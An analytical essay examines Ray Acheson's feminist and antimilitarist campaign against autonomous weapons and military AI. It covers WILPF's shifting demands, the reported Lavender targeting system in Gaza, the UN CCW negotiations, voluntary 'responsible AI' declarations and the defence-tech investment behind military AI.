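# Ray Acheson's feminist and antimilitarist case against autonomous weapons

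## Who is Ray Acheson, and what do they want banned?

Ray Acheson is a writer and campaigner who works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) as director of its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will. Acheson, who uses they/them pronouns, is one of the main feminist critics of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Since 2025 Acheson has asked governments to give up every military use of artificial intelligence, not just autonomous weapons. This request rests on antimilitarism, a general opposition to war, armed forces and weapons spending.

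### Career and organisations

Acheson did anti-prison work in high school or earlier, then antiwar work, and came to disarmament through an internship. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Ray Acheson* (2023), they recall going to Cambridge, Massachusetts, while still an undergraduate in Toronto, to work for Randall Forsberg, who had written the founding call of the 1980s Nuclear Freeze movement. The internship dealt with the arms trade and conventional weapons, but Forsberg's stories about the Freeze got Acheson interested in nuclear weapons. In 2005 Acheson became an intern at Reaching Critical Will in New York, and by 2007 they were running it. They remained interested in prisons, and their book *Abolishing State Violence* discusses bombs, borders and cages together.

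Felicity Ruby founded Reaching Critical Will in 1999 to open the UN's nuclear disarmament meetings to people outside them. Its staff sit in on negotiations, publish reports (sometimes daily), keep an archive of documents and lobby delegates. Acheson told the Wilson Center that departing diplomats send their successors to the programme's website to look up their country's past positions. The programme had three staff at the time of the interview, and it takes money from some governments but none from nuclear-armed ones. Acheson says that "all of our work that is analysis, is also advocacy," which matters to anyone using its meeting reports as evidence.

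Acheson represented WILPF on the steering committee of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) from 2008 to 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page. The coalition campaigned for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states negotiated in 2017 without the nuclear-armed powers, and received the Nobel Peace Prize that year. An older biography, the European Leadership Network's *Ray Acheson*, mentions that Acheson helped develop ICAN's strategy. Acheson's book *Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy* is about the campaign.

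The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 gave Acheson another model of how such work can succeed. Acheson told the Wilson Center that when the UN took up the arms trade, most governments said they could not see what it had to do with gender-based violence. About six years later, more than 100 governments had signed statements asking for a binding provision on such violence. Acheson credits Reaching Critical Will, the women's network of a small-arms coalition and a few other groups. This is a campaigner's own account of a campaign's effect, but it helps explain why Acheson is patient with demands that most governments currently reject.

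The relevant coalition on autonomous weapons is Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2012. In 2025 it reported having more than 270 member organisations working across 70 countries. WILPF joined at the start, and Acheson (2025) writes in *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond* that Reaching Critical Will sat on the coalition's steering committee "for many years".

WILPF is much older than any of these campaigns. Women opposed to the First World War started it in 1915, and it still opposes war as such. According to Acheson, it has believed since then that private profit from making the tools of war is the biggest obstacle to peace. Much of the debate over autonomous weapons is about whether a machine would obey the laws of war better or worse than a frightened soldier. WILPF argues that point too, but because it opposes war itself, it would still object to a weapon that complied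 with those laws. Acheson's interviewer mentioned activists who would replace nuclear deterrence with fast conventional missiles, cyber-attacks and sanctions. "I'm not going to say that," Acheson answered, and added that they did not promote other weapons as substitutes for nuclear ones.

In the programme's newsletter, *December 2025 E-News*, Acheson (2025) announced that the programme would lose its manager, Emma Bjertén, in March 2026 because of budget cuts at WILPF. Acheson appears to have stayed. They wrote a report on the Geneva talks in January 2026, and in late November WILPF's *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation* still listed them as programme director, though that page is weak evidence by itself because it still listed Bjertén too.

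### Drones, decision support and autonomous weapons

Acheson (2020) explains in *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots* that the operators of a remotely piloted drone fly it from a distance, select the target and choose when to fire. In American "signature strikes", for example, software shaped the choice of target, but a person made the choice and fired. Analysts collected video feeds, emails, social media and phone data, and algorithms searched them for patterns. Operators then attacked people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, often with no substantial intelligence about who they were.

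An AI decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people who formally decide on the attack. Acheson's most frequent example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Acheson (2025) relies on an investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The reporters found that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspects, and that the human check amounted to confirming that the target was male. One source said this took about 20 seconds. Since then, the United States has used AI-supported targeting on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) cites the American military's figure of more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April, and describes a system built to cut targeting decisions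 from days to seconds.

With an autonomous weapon, nobody approves the particular strike. Acheson's 2020 guide gives the example of a Russian automated gun that uses neural networks to choose its targets. It also lists systems it calls partly autonomous, including Iron Dome, the Israeli system that detects and destroys short-range rockets. In 2020 Acheson wrote about fully autonomous weapons mostly in the future tense. But *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for the November 2026 conference in Geneva, calls these weapons "already a reality".

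Decision-support systems are closer to autonomous weapons than the definitions suggest. Stop Killer Robots points out in its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on "Artificial intelligence"* that an army could turn a target-listing program into an autonomous weapon by connecting it to an armed platform. The campaign adds that a strike with only nominal human approval is already close to an autonomous one.

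Because of that worry, campaigners speak of meaningful human control, and not merely of a human in the process. The standard requires a person to understand and decide when, where and against whom force is used. Acheson applies it to selecting and engaging targets, which specialists call a weapon's critical functions, and includes control over the effects. Someone who spends 20 seconds confirming that a name is male has formally made a decision, but it is hard to see how that person has met the standard. Diplomats prefer a softer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At an online consultation that Acheson covered in January (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*), a few participants wanted the phrase strengthened so that people would always keep control of the critical functions.

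The diplomats meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has spent three years drafting possible rules in a document called the rolling text. The review conference of November 2026 could have opened treaty negotiations on this draft, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status.

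### Three different demands

Acheson campaigns against killer robots within a coalition, for an organisation and under their own name, and the demands differ between these roles. News coverage tends to present all opponents of these weapons as wanting the same ban.

In the 2025 submission, Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons by outlawing some systems and putting the rest under binding rules. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) insisted that states begin negotiating a legally binding instrument that year. Members differ on emphasis, and the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network stresses a total prohibition of autonomous weapons aimed at people. For other military AI, including decision support, the campaign asks for strong rules and an end to "unacceptable uses", but not a general ban.

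WILPF asks for a treaty that bans all autonomous weapons, instead of banning some and regulating others. WILPF (2025) repeated this on 13 May 2025 at informal UN consultations in New York, and called for a moratorium on development in the meantime. How much this differs from the position of Stop Killer Robots, which wants to regulate some autonomous weapons, depends a good deal on how the term is defined. WILPF defines an autonomous weapon as one that operates without meaningful human control, so a weapon that selects its own targets under tight human limits might not count. Under the more common definition, which depends only on whether a person intervenes after activation, the same weapon is autonomous and would be among those that Stop Killer Robots wants to regulate.

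The third demand differs from the first two however their terms are defined. In the submission of 7 April 2025, Acheson urges states to stop using AI for military purposes and to pursue a global ban on such use. The submission discusses software that predicts an adversary's operations, allocates resources or manages supply chains, as well as software that picks targets. Read literally, the ban would cover a program that schedules deliveries of spare parts. Acheson wrote the submission for WILPF, so this is the organisation's official demand as well as Acheson's own.

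Applying the wording of each demand to the cases above gives roughly this result:

| Demand | Remotely piloted drone | Decision support such as Lavender | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots, 2025: prohibit and regulate | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty, but under other strong rules | Banned or regulated, depending on the system |
| WILPF, May 2025: ban autonomous weapons | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty if a person decides on the strike | Banned |
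| Acheson for WILPF, April 2025: prohibit military AI | Banned only where it relies on AI | Banned | Banned |

WILPF does not approve of the weapons that its proposed treaty would leave out. It opposes armed drones too, on other grounds.

### How the position widened

In October 2018 Acheson published "To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots" in the American magazine The Nation. The WILPF guide, which first appeared in 2019 and reached its third edition in January 2020, made the same case at length. It called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons" and described this as the main demand of the whole campaign. By Acheson's account, WILPF and the coalition wanted the same thing at that point. The guide also mentions "prohibitions and regulations", but as the language of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states.

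In May 2024, WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) went further. It still requested a treaty covering only autonomous weapons, but it also recommended that states, activists and tech workers keep AI-enabled technologies away from militaries and police forces altogether and prevent, among other things, "software-generated kill lists". The submission cites the +972 investigation of Lavender, published the month before. Acheson did not write the submission alone, as WILPF UK's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) thanks WILPF UK member Taniel Yusef for contributing to it.

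Eleven months later the recommendation had become a demand for a global prohibition. All three documents ask tech workers and engineers to make a pledge, and its wording shows the change most clearly. In 2020 the pledge was never to help develop fully autonomous weapons. By 2024 the word "fully" had gone, and in 2025 the pledge covered "AI technologies for military use". Much of the reasoning stayed the same. A passage warning that algorithms would make "a perfect killing machine", without the empathy or conscience that might hold a soldier back, appears almost unchanged in 2020 and 2025, first about autonomous weapons and then about military AI in general. It fits autonomous weapons better, because a lack of mercy is a serious defect in a system that decides whom to kill but not obviously one in a logistics program. The case for the wider ban therefore depends on Acheson's other arguments,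 about profit, surveillance, environmental damage and the technology's tendency to spread.

The widening may come partly from the question Acheson was answering. The General Assembly resolution behind the 2025 submission asked for views on military AI "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", so a paper about those weapons alone would not have answered it. But Stop Killer Robots responded to the same resolution and asked for regulation, which suggests that the difference comes from conviction.

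On 8 May 2025 Acheson extended the demand again, to police use of AI, in an article whose introduction says that WILPF has "long called" for a ban on both autonomous weapons and military AI. That is right about autonomous weapons but overstated for military AI, since the 2020 guide doesn't call for such a ban and the 2024 submission stops short of asking for a treaty on it. Five days later, in New York, WILPF's statement covered only autonomous weapons, the subject of the meeting. The organisation seems to hold both positions and to choose between them depending on the forum. That autumn Acheson argued for the wider ban before diplomats at a UN side event on bias in military AI, hosted by Germany and a Stockholm research institute.

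Acheson has shown no sign of retreating from their position in 2026. Their January report from the Geneva process records other people's objections to the rolling text and contains no new demands. Just after the November conference, WILPF's disarmament page listed the abolition of "war and weapons" among the programme's aims, which is broader than anything Acheson has asked the UN to do about AI.

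## Why does Acheson call autonomous weapons a feminist issue?

Acheson argues that autonomous weapons would bring assumptions about gender and race into decisions about whom to kill, and that armies already act on such assumptions when they treat men as fighters because they are men. They made this case in October 2020 in two papers for Reaching Critical Will, *Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy* and *Autonomous Weapons and Gender-Based Violence*. The publisher's announcement, *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (2020), describes the weapons as "manifestations of the broader policies and structures of violence". On that view, banning the weapons would address only part of the problem. Acheson repeated much of the argument in the UN submission of April 2025 and in a talk that October, adding evidence from Gaza.

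### How gender gets into a weapon

Acheson's argument starts with a general claim about technology. The undated essay *Feminist and Queer Perspectives on the Violence of Weaponised Security* follows the scholar Judy Wajcman, who holds that gender relations are "materialised in technology", meaning that people build their ideas about men and women into the things they make, usually without noticing. Acheson thinks this bias comes from the surrounding culture, so hiring more women to write the code wouldn't remove it. They don't think machines are masculine by nature or that the gender of the individual engineer matters much. The claim is hard to test because no design team's make-up could count against it, and Acheson's concrete cases are more convincing.

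Militarised masculinity is one of the ideas that Acheson says people build into autonomous weapons. This norm ties being a man to readiness for violence, domination and armed protection. Acheson's main example is nuclear policy. Carol Cohn, who began studying nuclear strategists in 1984, showed with Sara Ruddick and Felicity Ruby that people in that field treated disarmament as feminine, and therefore as weak and irrational. Acheson says that officials of nuclear-armed states still dismiss abolitionists as naive and emotional. If feeling is a weakness, a weapon that feels nothing looks like an improvement on a soldier. Acheson says such weapons would "execute the mission of patriarchy", by which Acheson means domination, dehumanisation and marginalisation.

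The way diplomats talk offers some independent support for this. Santos de Carvalho (2018), in *A 'Male' Future*, analysed texts from the UN talks on autonomous weapons and found that arguments against a ban stereotyped the weapons by gender and cast the country using them as a male protector. Supporters of a ban criticised this only indirectly. Because the study concerns language, it is evidence about how people defend these weapons, not about how engineers design them.

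Acheson uses drone strikes to connect culture to code. Signature strikes already rely on patterns of behaviour, but an autonomous weapon would need its pattern in advance, as a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings or data that the system treats as a target. Acheson lists infrared emissions, shape and biometric information as likely components. Whoever writes the profile decides which bodies count as a threat, and the weapon then applies that decision to everyone it detects. Campaigners call this digital dehumanisation, meaning that machines sort and act on people as data, and Acheson calls the weapons "categorisation machines".

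An autonomous weapon could kill the wrong people by mistake, for instance because its face recognition works badly on darker skin. It could also work correctly and kill the people its owner intended. Acheson warns that a government could write a target profile for people of a certain skin colour, people wearing religious dress, or trans women.

The target-profile argument doesn't apply to every autonomous weapon. A system that shoots down rockets needs a profile of a rocket, and it is hard to see how militarised masculinity would affect that profile. The argument therefore supports a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people much better than it supports WILPF's demand to ban all autonomous weapons.

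### Men as a category of target

Acheson worked on the use of sex in targeting before they wrote about patriarchy and autonomous weapons. *Sex and Drone Strikes* (Acheson, Moyes and Nash, 2014) examined reports that the United States treated being male as a sign of being a militant. It started from a May 2012 New York Times article, which reported that the US government counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

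The evidence was disputed at the time. A presidential aide called the article's description a "wild oversimplification". In a 2013 policy footnote, the government said it did not consider all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. Acheson, Moyes and Nash replied that the policy applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", which the government hadn't defined, and that it still allowed sex to be one component of a signature. They also cited a count of named people killed by drones in Pakistan, in which 579 of 701 were male. That figure proves little, because if most militants in the area were men, even a perfectly accurate campaign would have killed mostly men. Acheson, Moyes and Nash acknowledge that the policies "remain opaque".

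Its main objection is moral and doesn't depend on the numbers. People have no control over their sex, so an army that systematically uses it in targeting strips a section of society of protection from attack. The laws of war also require an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian. Treating maleness as evidence of militancy reverses that presumption, so the dead man's family has to show that he was innocent.

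The paper calls the practice gender-based violence, which it defines as violence against a person based on their sex or gender. Acheson, Moyes and Nash accept that the attacker's motive is to kill militants and that sex is only a clue. They say that using sex as a proxy for another identity is enough, much as racial profiling is objectionable even when the police officer only wants to catch thieves. Whether the label fits depends on whether one requires a hostile motive. Some readers will find it strained, since the term more often brings to mind violence against women, but the complaint about the practice does not depend on the label.

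Acheson also thinks the practice harms people who are never near a strike. Treating every man as a potential fighter implies that men are violent and expendable and that women are weak and need protecting. Acheson argues that these assumptions help keep women out of political authority. The 2014 paper gives an example from the Syrian city of Homs, where the government reportedly agreed that February to let "innocent civilians" leave, and singled out women, children, the wounded and the elderly. The American ambassador to the UN objected to the wording. The paper supports the objection but adds that American drone policy weakened the ambassador's standing to make it.

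### Lavender and the 20-second check

Acheson's *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025) focuses mainly on Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza, in a war that Acheson calls a genocide. The facts come from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the software.

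According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar machine that could use clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found that 90 percent were correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people. One officer said that on days without enough targets, they lowered the threshold for attack, and the system began to flag police and civil defence workers.

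Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and signalled when they entered their family homes. The air force then bombed them there, usually at night. (WILPF's 2024 submission misnames the program "Go Daddy".) Two officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

According to the officers, they took 20 seconds to check that a junior target was male because the army believed there were no women in the two groups' military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. One officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said it doesn't take long to recognise a male or female voice.

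An invented example shows what this check can do. Suppose that software marks 1,000 people and gets 100 of them wrong, and that 20 of those 100 are women. Suppose too that all 900 real fighters are men. A reviewer who checks only for maleness removes the 20 women and passes 980 men, 80 of whom aren't fighters. The error rate drops from 10 percent to about 8, so the check has some value. But it catches every wrongly marked woman and not one wrongly marked man, and if all 100 mistakes had been men it would have caught nothing. The officers described the same gap: when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother, nobody was in a position to notice. (Multiplying 37,000 by 10 percent would not give the real number of mistakes, because the army kept moving the threshold.)

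Acheson told the UN meeting that this amounted to a "categorisation of all men" as terrorists or militants. That goes further than the reporting, in which the male check applied only to people the software had already marked for other reasons. Most men in Gaza were not on the list. The officers' account does support the narrower claim from 2014, that an army used sex to decide whether a strike could go ahead. The check kept women from being named as targets but did little to protect them, because the bombs fell on houses with families inside. The officers said that most of the thousands killed were women, children or other people not involved in the fighting.

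The Israeli military rejects much of this. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it says that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people eligible for attack. It denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and officers to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

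The two accounts are partly about different things, since the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. But some of the evidence about prediction doesn't depend on anonymous sources. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the unit's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks the results and sets a threshold. He also insisted that humans make the decisions. So a system like this very probably existed, and the remaining question is how much its users checked.

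*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI from the war's ninth month, concluded that nobody could fully judge the reports without access to the systems, but that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military, taken together, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The American campaign in Iran raises the same worry on a larger scale, but the number of targets struck doesn't show what each reviewer checked, so we can't assume the findings about Lavender apply there.

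### Who answers for a mistake?

Acheson asks who is to blame when software helps to kill civilians: the commander who ordered its use, the programmer, or the company that built it. "We cannot lock up a machine for committing war crimes," they write, and they fear that victims would get no justice. The second of the 2020 papers links this accountability gap to gender by comparing it with the impunity that already exists for gendered violence.

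Lavender is an awkward example of the gap because many people made decisions. Someone labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data, others approved the lists after the sample and lowered the threshold, and officers authorised the strikes. An investigator with access could probably name them all. The difficulty is that each person contributed a small part that looked defensible, and the last person in the chain felt he was only "a stamp of approval".

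Heller (2023), an international lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, answers the accountability objection by comparing the machines' mistakes with human ones. The law already leaves many honest mistakes by soldiers unpunished, so an unpunished mistake by a machine may not be much of a change. This is a fair reply about criminal guilt for single errors, but it does less to address an error rate that an army knows in advance and accepts, as one of the Lavender officers said they did.

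### Would a machine without anger do less harm?

Acheson has relied on Heller's analysis of signature strikes since 2014, but Heller argues for autonomous weapons on the grounds that humans are bad at targeting. He says soldiers are frightened, angry and subject to cognitive biases, and that a machine without these weaknesses could follow the laws of war more closely. Acheson responds by warning of a perfect killing machine, because software would never hesitate or challenge an order as a soldier might.

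Both Heller and Acheson could cite B., the officer in the Lavender story. Speaking from experience, he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is Heller's point. But he also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Acheson fears that if killing becomes easier, there may be more of it.

To decide the matter, we would need to know how often soldiers spare people their orders allow them to kill, and how often they kill people the law protects. Neither side has these figures. Acheson quotes scholars on the moral value of emotion but doesn't make this comparison. The claim that software never objects fits a classifier like Lavender better than it fits current language models, which their makers train to refuse some requests, although an army could ask for a version without the refusals.

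Some supporters of autonomous weapons say that robots wouldn't rape because they feel no lust. WILPF replies that states and armed groups order sexual violence as a weapon, and that someone could program a machine to commit it. Others had already made this reply. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, says that these supporters mistake rape in war for an opportunistic crime by undisciplined men. *What's Wrong with the Idea that 'Robots don't Rape'?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), adds that a soldier can refuse an illegal order to rape, while a robot cannot.

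These replies show that autonomous weapons wouldn't end rape in war, but not that they wouldn't reduce it. Soldiers also rape without orders, and replacing such a soldier with a robot would remove that danger. Acheson's better answer is that war itself raises the risk of sexual violence, at home and in the wider community as well as at the front. If autonomous weapons make governments more willing to fight, total sexual violence could rise without the machines committing any. The argument depends heavily on that condition, which Acheson supports mainly by analogy with drones, which let operators attack without facing retaliation.

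### Bias, accuracy and what better engineering would change

Some bias can be fixed. Acheson mentions face recognition that works poorly for people of colour, voice recognition that works poorly for women, and image software that labels anyone in a kitchen as a woman. The footnote for this list cites a 2018 study of commercial programs that guess gender from faces. Better training data can reduce errors like these, and the study is eight years old, so its results may be out of date.

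Such errors in a weapon would affect different groups of people. *Does Military AI Have Gender* (Chandler, 2021) is a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, and a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of it describes two of the risks. Face recognition could make men "hyper-visible as targets" whether or not they were combatants, while women of colour might be misrecognised more often. A single fix for "gender bias" would be unlikely to help both groups.

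Acheson answers the engineers by drawing on Ingvild Bode, a professor who locates bias in the data, in the design, and in use, where people come to rely on a system and feed its outputs into later decisions. Cleaner data helps only with the first. Lavender is an example. One officer complained that nobody had a firm definition of a Hamas operative, so it was unclear whether the term covered a man who had left the group or one who helped without a salary. Better data could not settle this, because it is a decision about whom the army is willing to kill. People also chose to keep the final check minimal. By B.'s account, officers at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time.

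Acheson doubts that anyone with power will try to restore the checks, though a defender of military AI could reply that commanders are able to. Acheson says that the world's largest AI producers are rejecting attempts to reduce bias, but the evidence in the submission is about the American government, which in 2025 removed "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with its AI safety institute. That is a reasonable worry about one government at one time, but it doesn't show that nobody can reduce bias.

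The weakest part of the submission is the claim that AI is too inaccurate to use. Acheson cites a government trial, reported in September 2024, which found AI "worse than humans in every way at summarising information". Language models have improved a great deal since then, and summarising documents was never a good test of how well AI picks targets. Other support is older, including a 1999 quotation on how the "linear" processes of computers may never match the logic of war. A useful test would compare the mistakes of a targeting system with those of human analysts working on the same people. Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate is alarming, but without the analysts' error rate we can't tell whether the software was worse than the people it replaced.

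Several of Acheson's objections would still apply if the software became very accurate. A government that wanted to hunt an ethnic minority would be more dangerous with an accurate weapon than with an inaccurate one. Acheson, Moyes and Nash say explicitly that their moral and legal objections to using sex to select targets apply regardless of any inaccuracy it introduces. The objection about dehumanisation also remains, since even a correct match reduces a person to a pattern. But that objection may not be specific to autonomous weapons, because an artillery crew firing at map coordinates also knows nothing about the people it hits. Acheson, who opposes artillery too, can accept the comparison, but someone who accepts some wars will want to know why targeting people by a software pattern is worse than firing at map coordinates.

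Other feminist scholars approach these weapons differently. Roff-Perkins looked at the tall, broad-shouldered, V-shaped bodies of humanoid robots built for the American military and worried that people would learn from them that war is a man's business. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume, examines the campaigners' own standard, meaningful human control, through liberal, critical race and post-modern feminism.

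In *A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Jones (2018) makes the most direct challenge to the focus on autonomous weapons. Jones objects to treating these weapons as exceptional and would instead examine how people delegate killing to many technologies, including civilian ones. Acheson's best evidence fits this broader kind of delegation better than it fits autonomous weapons, because pilots carried out the signature strikes and officers checked Lavender's targets by listening for a man's voice.

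## Why does Acheson reject "responsible" military AI?

Acheson thinks military AI spreads violence even when armies follow careful rules for using it. Governments that want such rules call the approach "responsible AI". The American defence department brought the idea into military policy with a strategy in 2018 and five ethical principles in 2020. Since 2023, governments have made international promises to follow this approach, none of them legally binding.

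### What the voluntary rules ask for

The United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. States that join it promise, among other things, to use military AI in line with international law, to test it, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Arms Control Association welcomed the proposal as a positive signal but thought it too weak for the risks (*U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate*, 2023).

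The proposal came at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 and produced 20 principles. According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn, signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also agree to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

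Support for these texts has shrunk. Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed on the day. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, counted 40 signatories later that month, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 document, and was unsure whether there would be another summit. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, not including the United States or China. Delegates told Reuters reporter Victoria Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant, so the drop may have little to do with the principles.

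Acheson has written very little about either initiative by name. The April 2025 submission and the article of 8 May 2025 mention neither. Acheson objects to governing military AI at all when governments could prohibit it. In the May article, Acheson calls governance "insufficient in the face of the profits and power" that developers want, and prohibition "the only responsible path".

Acheson comes closest to judging a voluntary text in a passage on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where 60 governments endorsed a pledge on ethical and safe AI and the United States and Britain refused. Acheson cites the refusals as a sign that the largest AI producers are moving away from such commitments. Later events support that reading, at least for the United States. It did not endorse the A Coruña principles, and in December 2025 it was one of five states to vote against a UN resolution on military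 AI, which 167 supported. The resolution's main decision was to hold informal talks (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*).

Acheson has supported non-binding texts elsewhere, so they can't be objecting to the REAIM principles only because the principles are voluntary. Reaching Critical Will's *The use of explosive weapons in populated areas* backs a political declaration on the bombing of towns and cities, and Acheson's *Report on the March 2021 consultations on a political declaration* (2021) discusses the need to stigmatise and stop that violence. Campaigners wanted the declaration to make armies give up the practice, whereas the REAIM principles describe how armies can keep using AI.

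### How AI could spread violence

Acheson's argument begins with drones, which Acheson worries make governments more willing to fight because their own soldiers are out of reach. Acheson expects AI to make governments even more willing to use force, especially against an opponent without similar systems.

The 2026 war with Iran supports part of this argument. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, and American officials have credited AI with speeding up the work. This is evidence that AI lets an army strike more targets once a war has begun, but it doesn't show that AI made either government more willing to start one. Acheson offers no study of how governments make that decision.

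Acheson also argues that the risk shifts to people in poorer countries, and that these countries have become testing grounds for systems that richer countries build. Gaza fits this description. Acheson expects rich people to use the same tools against the poor at home, through policing and border enforcement. But Acheson overstates the division when they write that countries of the Global South are not developing or using these weapons, since the same submission describes an Indian-American alliance to build AI-enabled drones.

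The argument is stronger on personal data. Acheson cites Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who argue that commercial AI models contain personal data and that no existing method reliably keeps it from contributing to military surveillance and targeting. A person who posts a photograph or carries a phone may therefore supply material for a target list without knowing it. The digital rights advocates Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) noticed the same problem at a UN meeting in June 2026. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, they write that delegates treated face-recognition outputs and records of people's movements as neutral technical inputs, although mass surveillance often produces them. But their conclusion differs from Acheson's. They think existing human rights law already limits how armies may collect such data, and they want states to apply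 it.

The environmental argument is much weaker as a case against military AI in particular. It may be a good reason to build fewer data centres, but it applies to a chatbot as much as to a targeting system. Acheson cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' demand for power would grow 160 percent by 2030, and a Morgan Stanley projection of 2.5 billion tonnes of emissions from the industry. Acheson acknowledges that these harms come from commercial AI and says that armies will add to them. Their evidence on the military side is that the Pentagon's computing agency manages 40,000 servers, but that figure covers all its computing, and AI's share is unclear.

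### Who makes money from it?

Acheson thinks companies will keep finding new uses for these tools because each use makes money. The idea comes partly from the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who calls AI "expansionist" in its technological foundations because it needs ever more data and its makers keep looking for more tasks for it. Acheson made the commercial argument in February 2025 in "The Tech Broligarch Nightmare", an essay for the left-wing magazine CounterPunch, and drew on it heavily for the submission two months later.

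Venture capital firms reportedly put nearly $100 billion into military technology start-ups from 2021 through 2023, according to Roberto González's 2024 paper for the Costs of War project at Brown University. In a 2022 report, Jack Poulson of the research group Tech Inquiry put government awards between 2018 and 2022 at $13.5 billion for Microsoft, $10.2 billion for Amazon and $4.3 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, or about $28 billion in all. Acheson says this money came from military budgets, although the title of Poulson's report also mentions intelligence agencies and law enforcement.

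Newer figures also show growth, but from a much lower base. Noema's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* cites Crunchbase data that put venture capital investment in American defence start-ups at around $3 billion in 2024, more than ten times the 2019 level. Deals then reached a record in 2025. González's $100 billion total works out at about $33 billion a year, eleven times the Crunchbase figure, so the two must cover different things. The $100 billion depends on a broad definition of military technology. None of these totals isolates AI, and some of what armies pay the big companies is for ordinary data storage.

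Acheson's main example of how one use leads to another is Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons. Citing the defence writer Michael Klare, Acheson says the company started in 2017 with AI-enabled surveillance around American military bases. It then won contracts for surveillance towers on the Mexican border, and later for surveillance and attack drones. By early 2025 it was developing a prototype for a medium-sized Air Force drone that would launch salvos of smaller ones. In January 2025 it announced a billion-dollar factory in Ohio that could eventually make tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year.

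Anduril has kept growing since then. *The War Over Defense Tech*, an essay from October 2025, reports that Anduril and Palantir, a data-analysis company, had received many billions of dollars in contracts since January 2025. A former senior director at Anduril had just become the Army's second-highest civilian official. Palantir also had a new $30 million contract to help the American immigration agency track migrants.

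Anduril's history shows that one company can sell closely related technology to border guards and air forces. But the border towers may not have led to the drones, because Anduril set out to be a defence company and might have built the drones anyway. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, also says the new firms could reduce military spending. The Nation (2026) reports that he suggested the United States could perhaps halve its trillion-dollar defence budget and be better defended if it stopped buying the "wrong things". A contractor's sales pitch is poor evidence of future savings, and even if he were right, cheaper weapons would add to Acheson's worry about the threshold for war.

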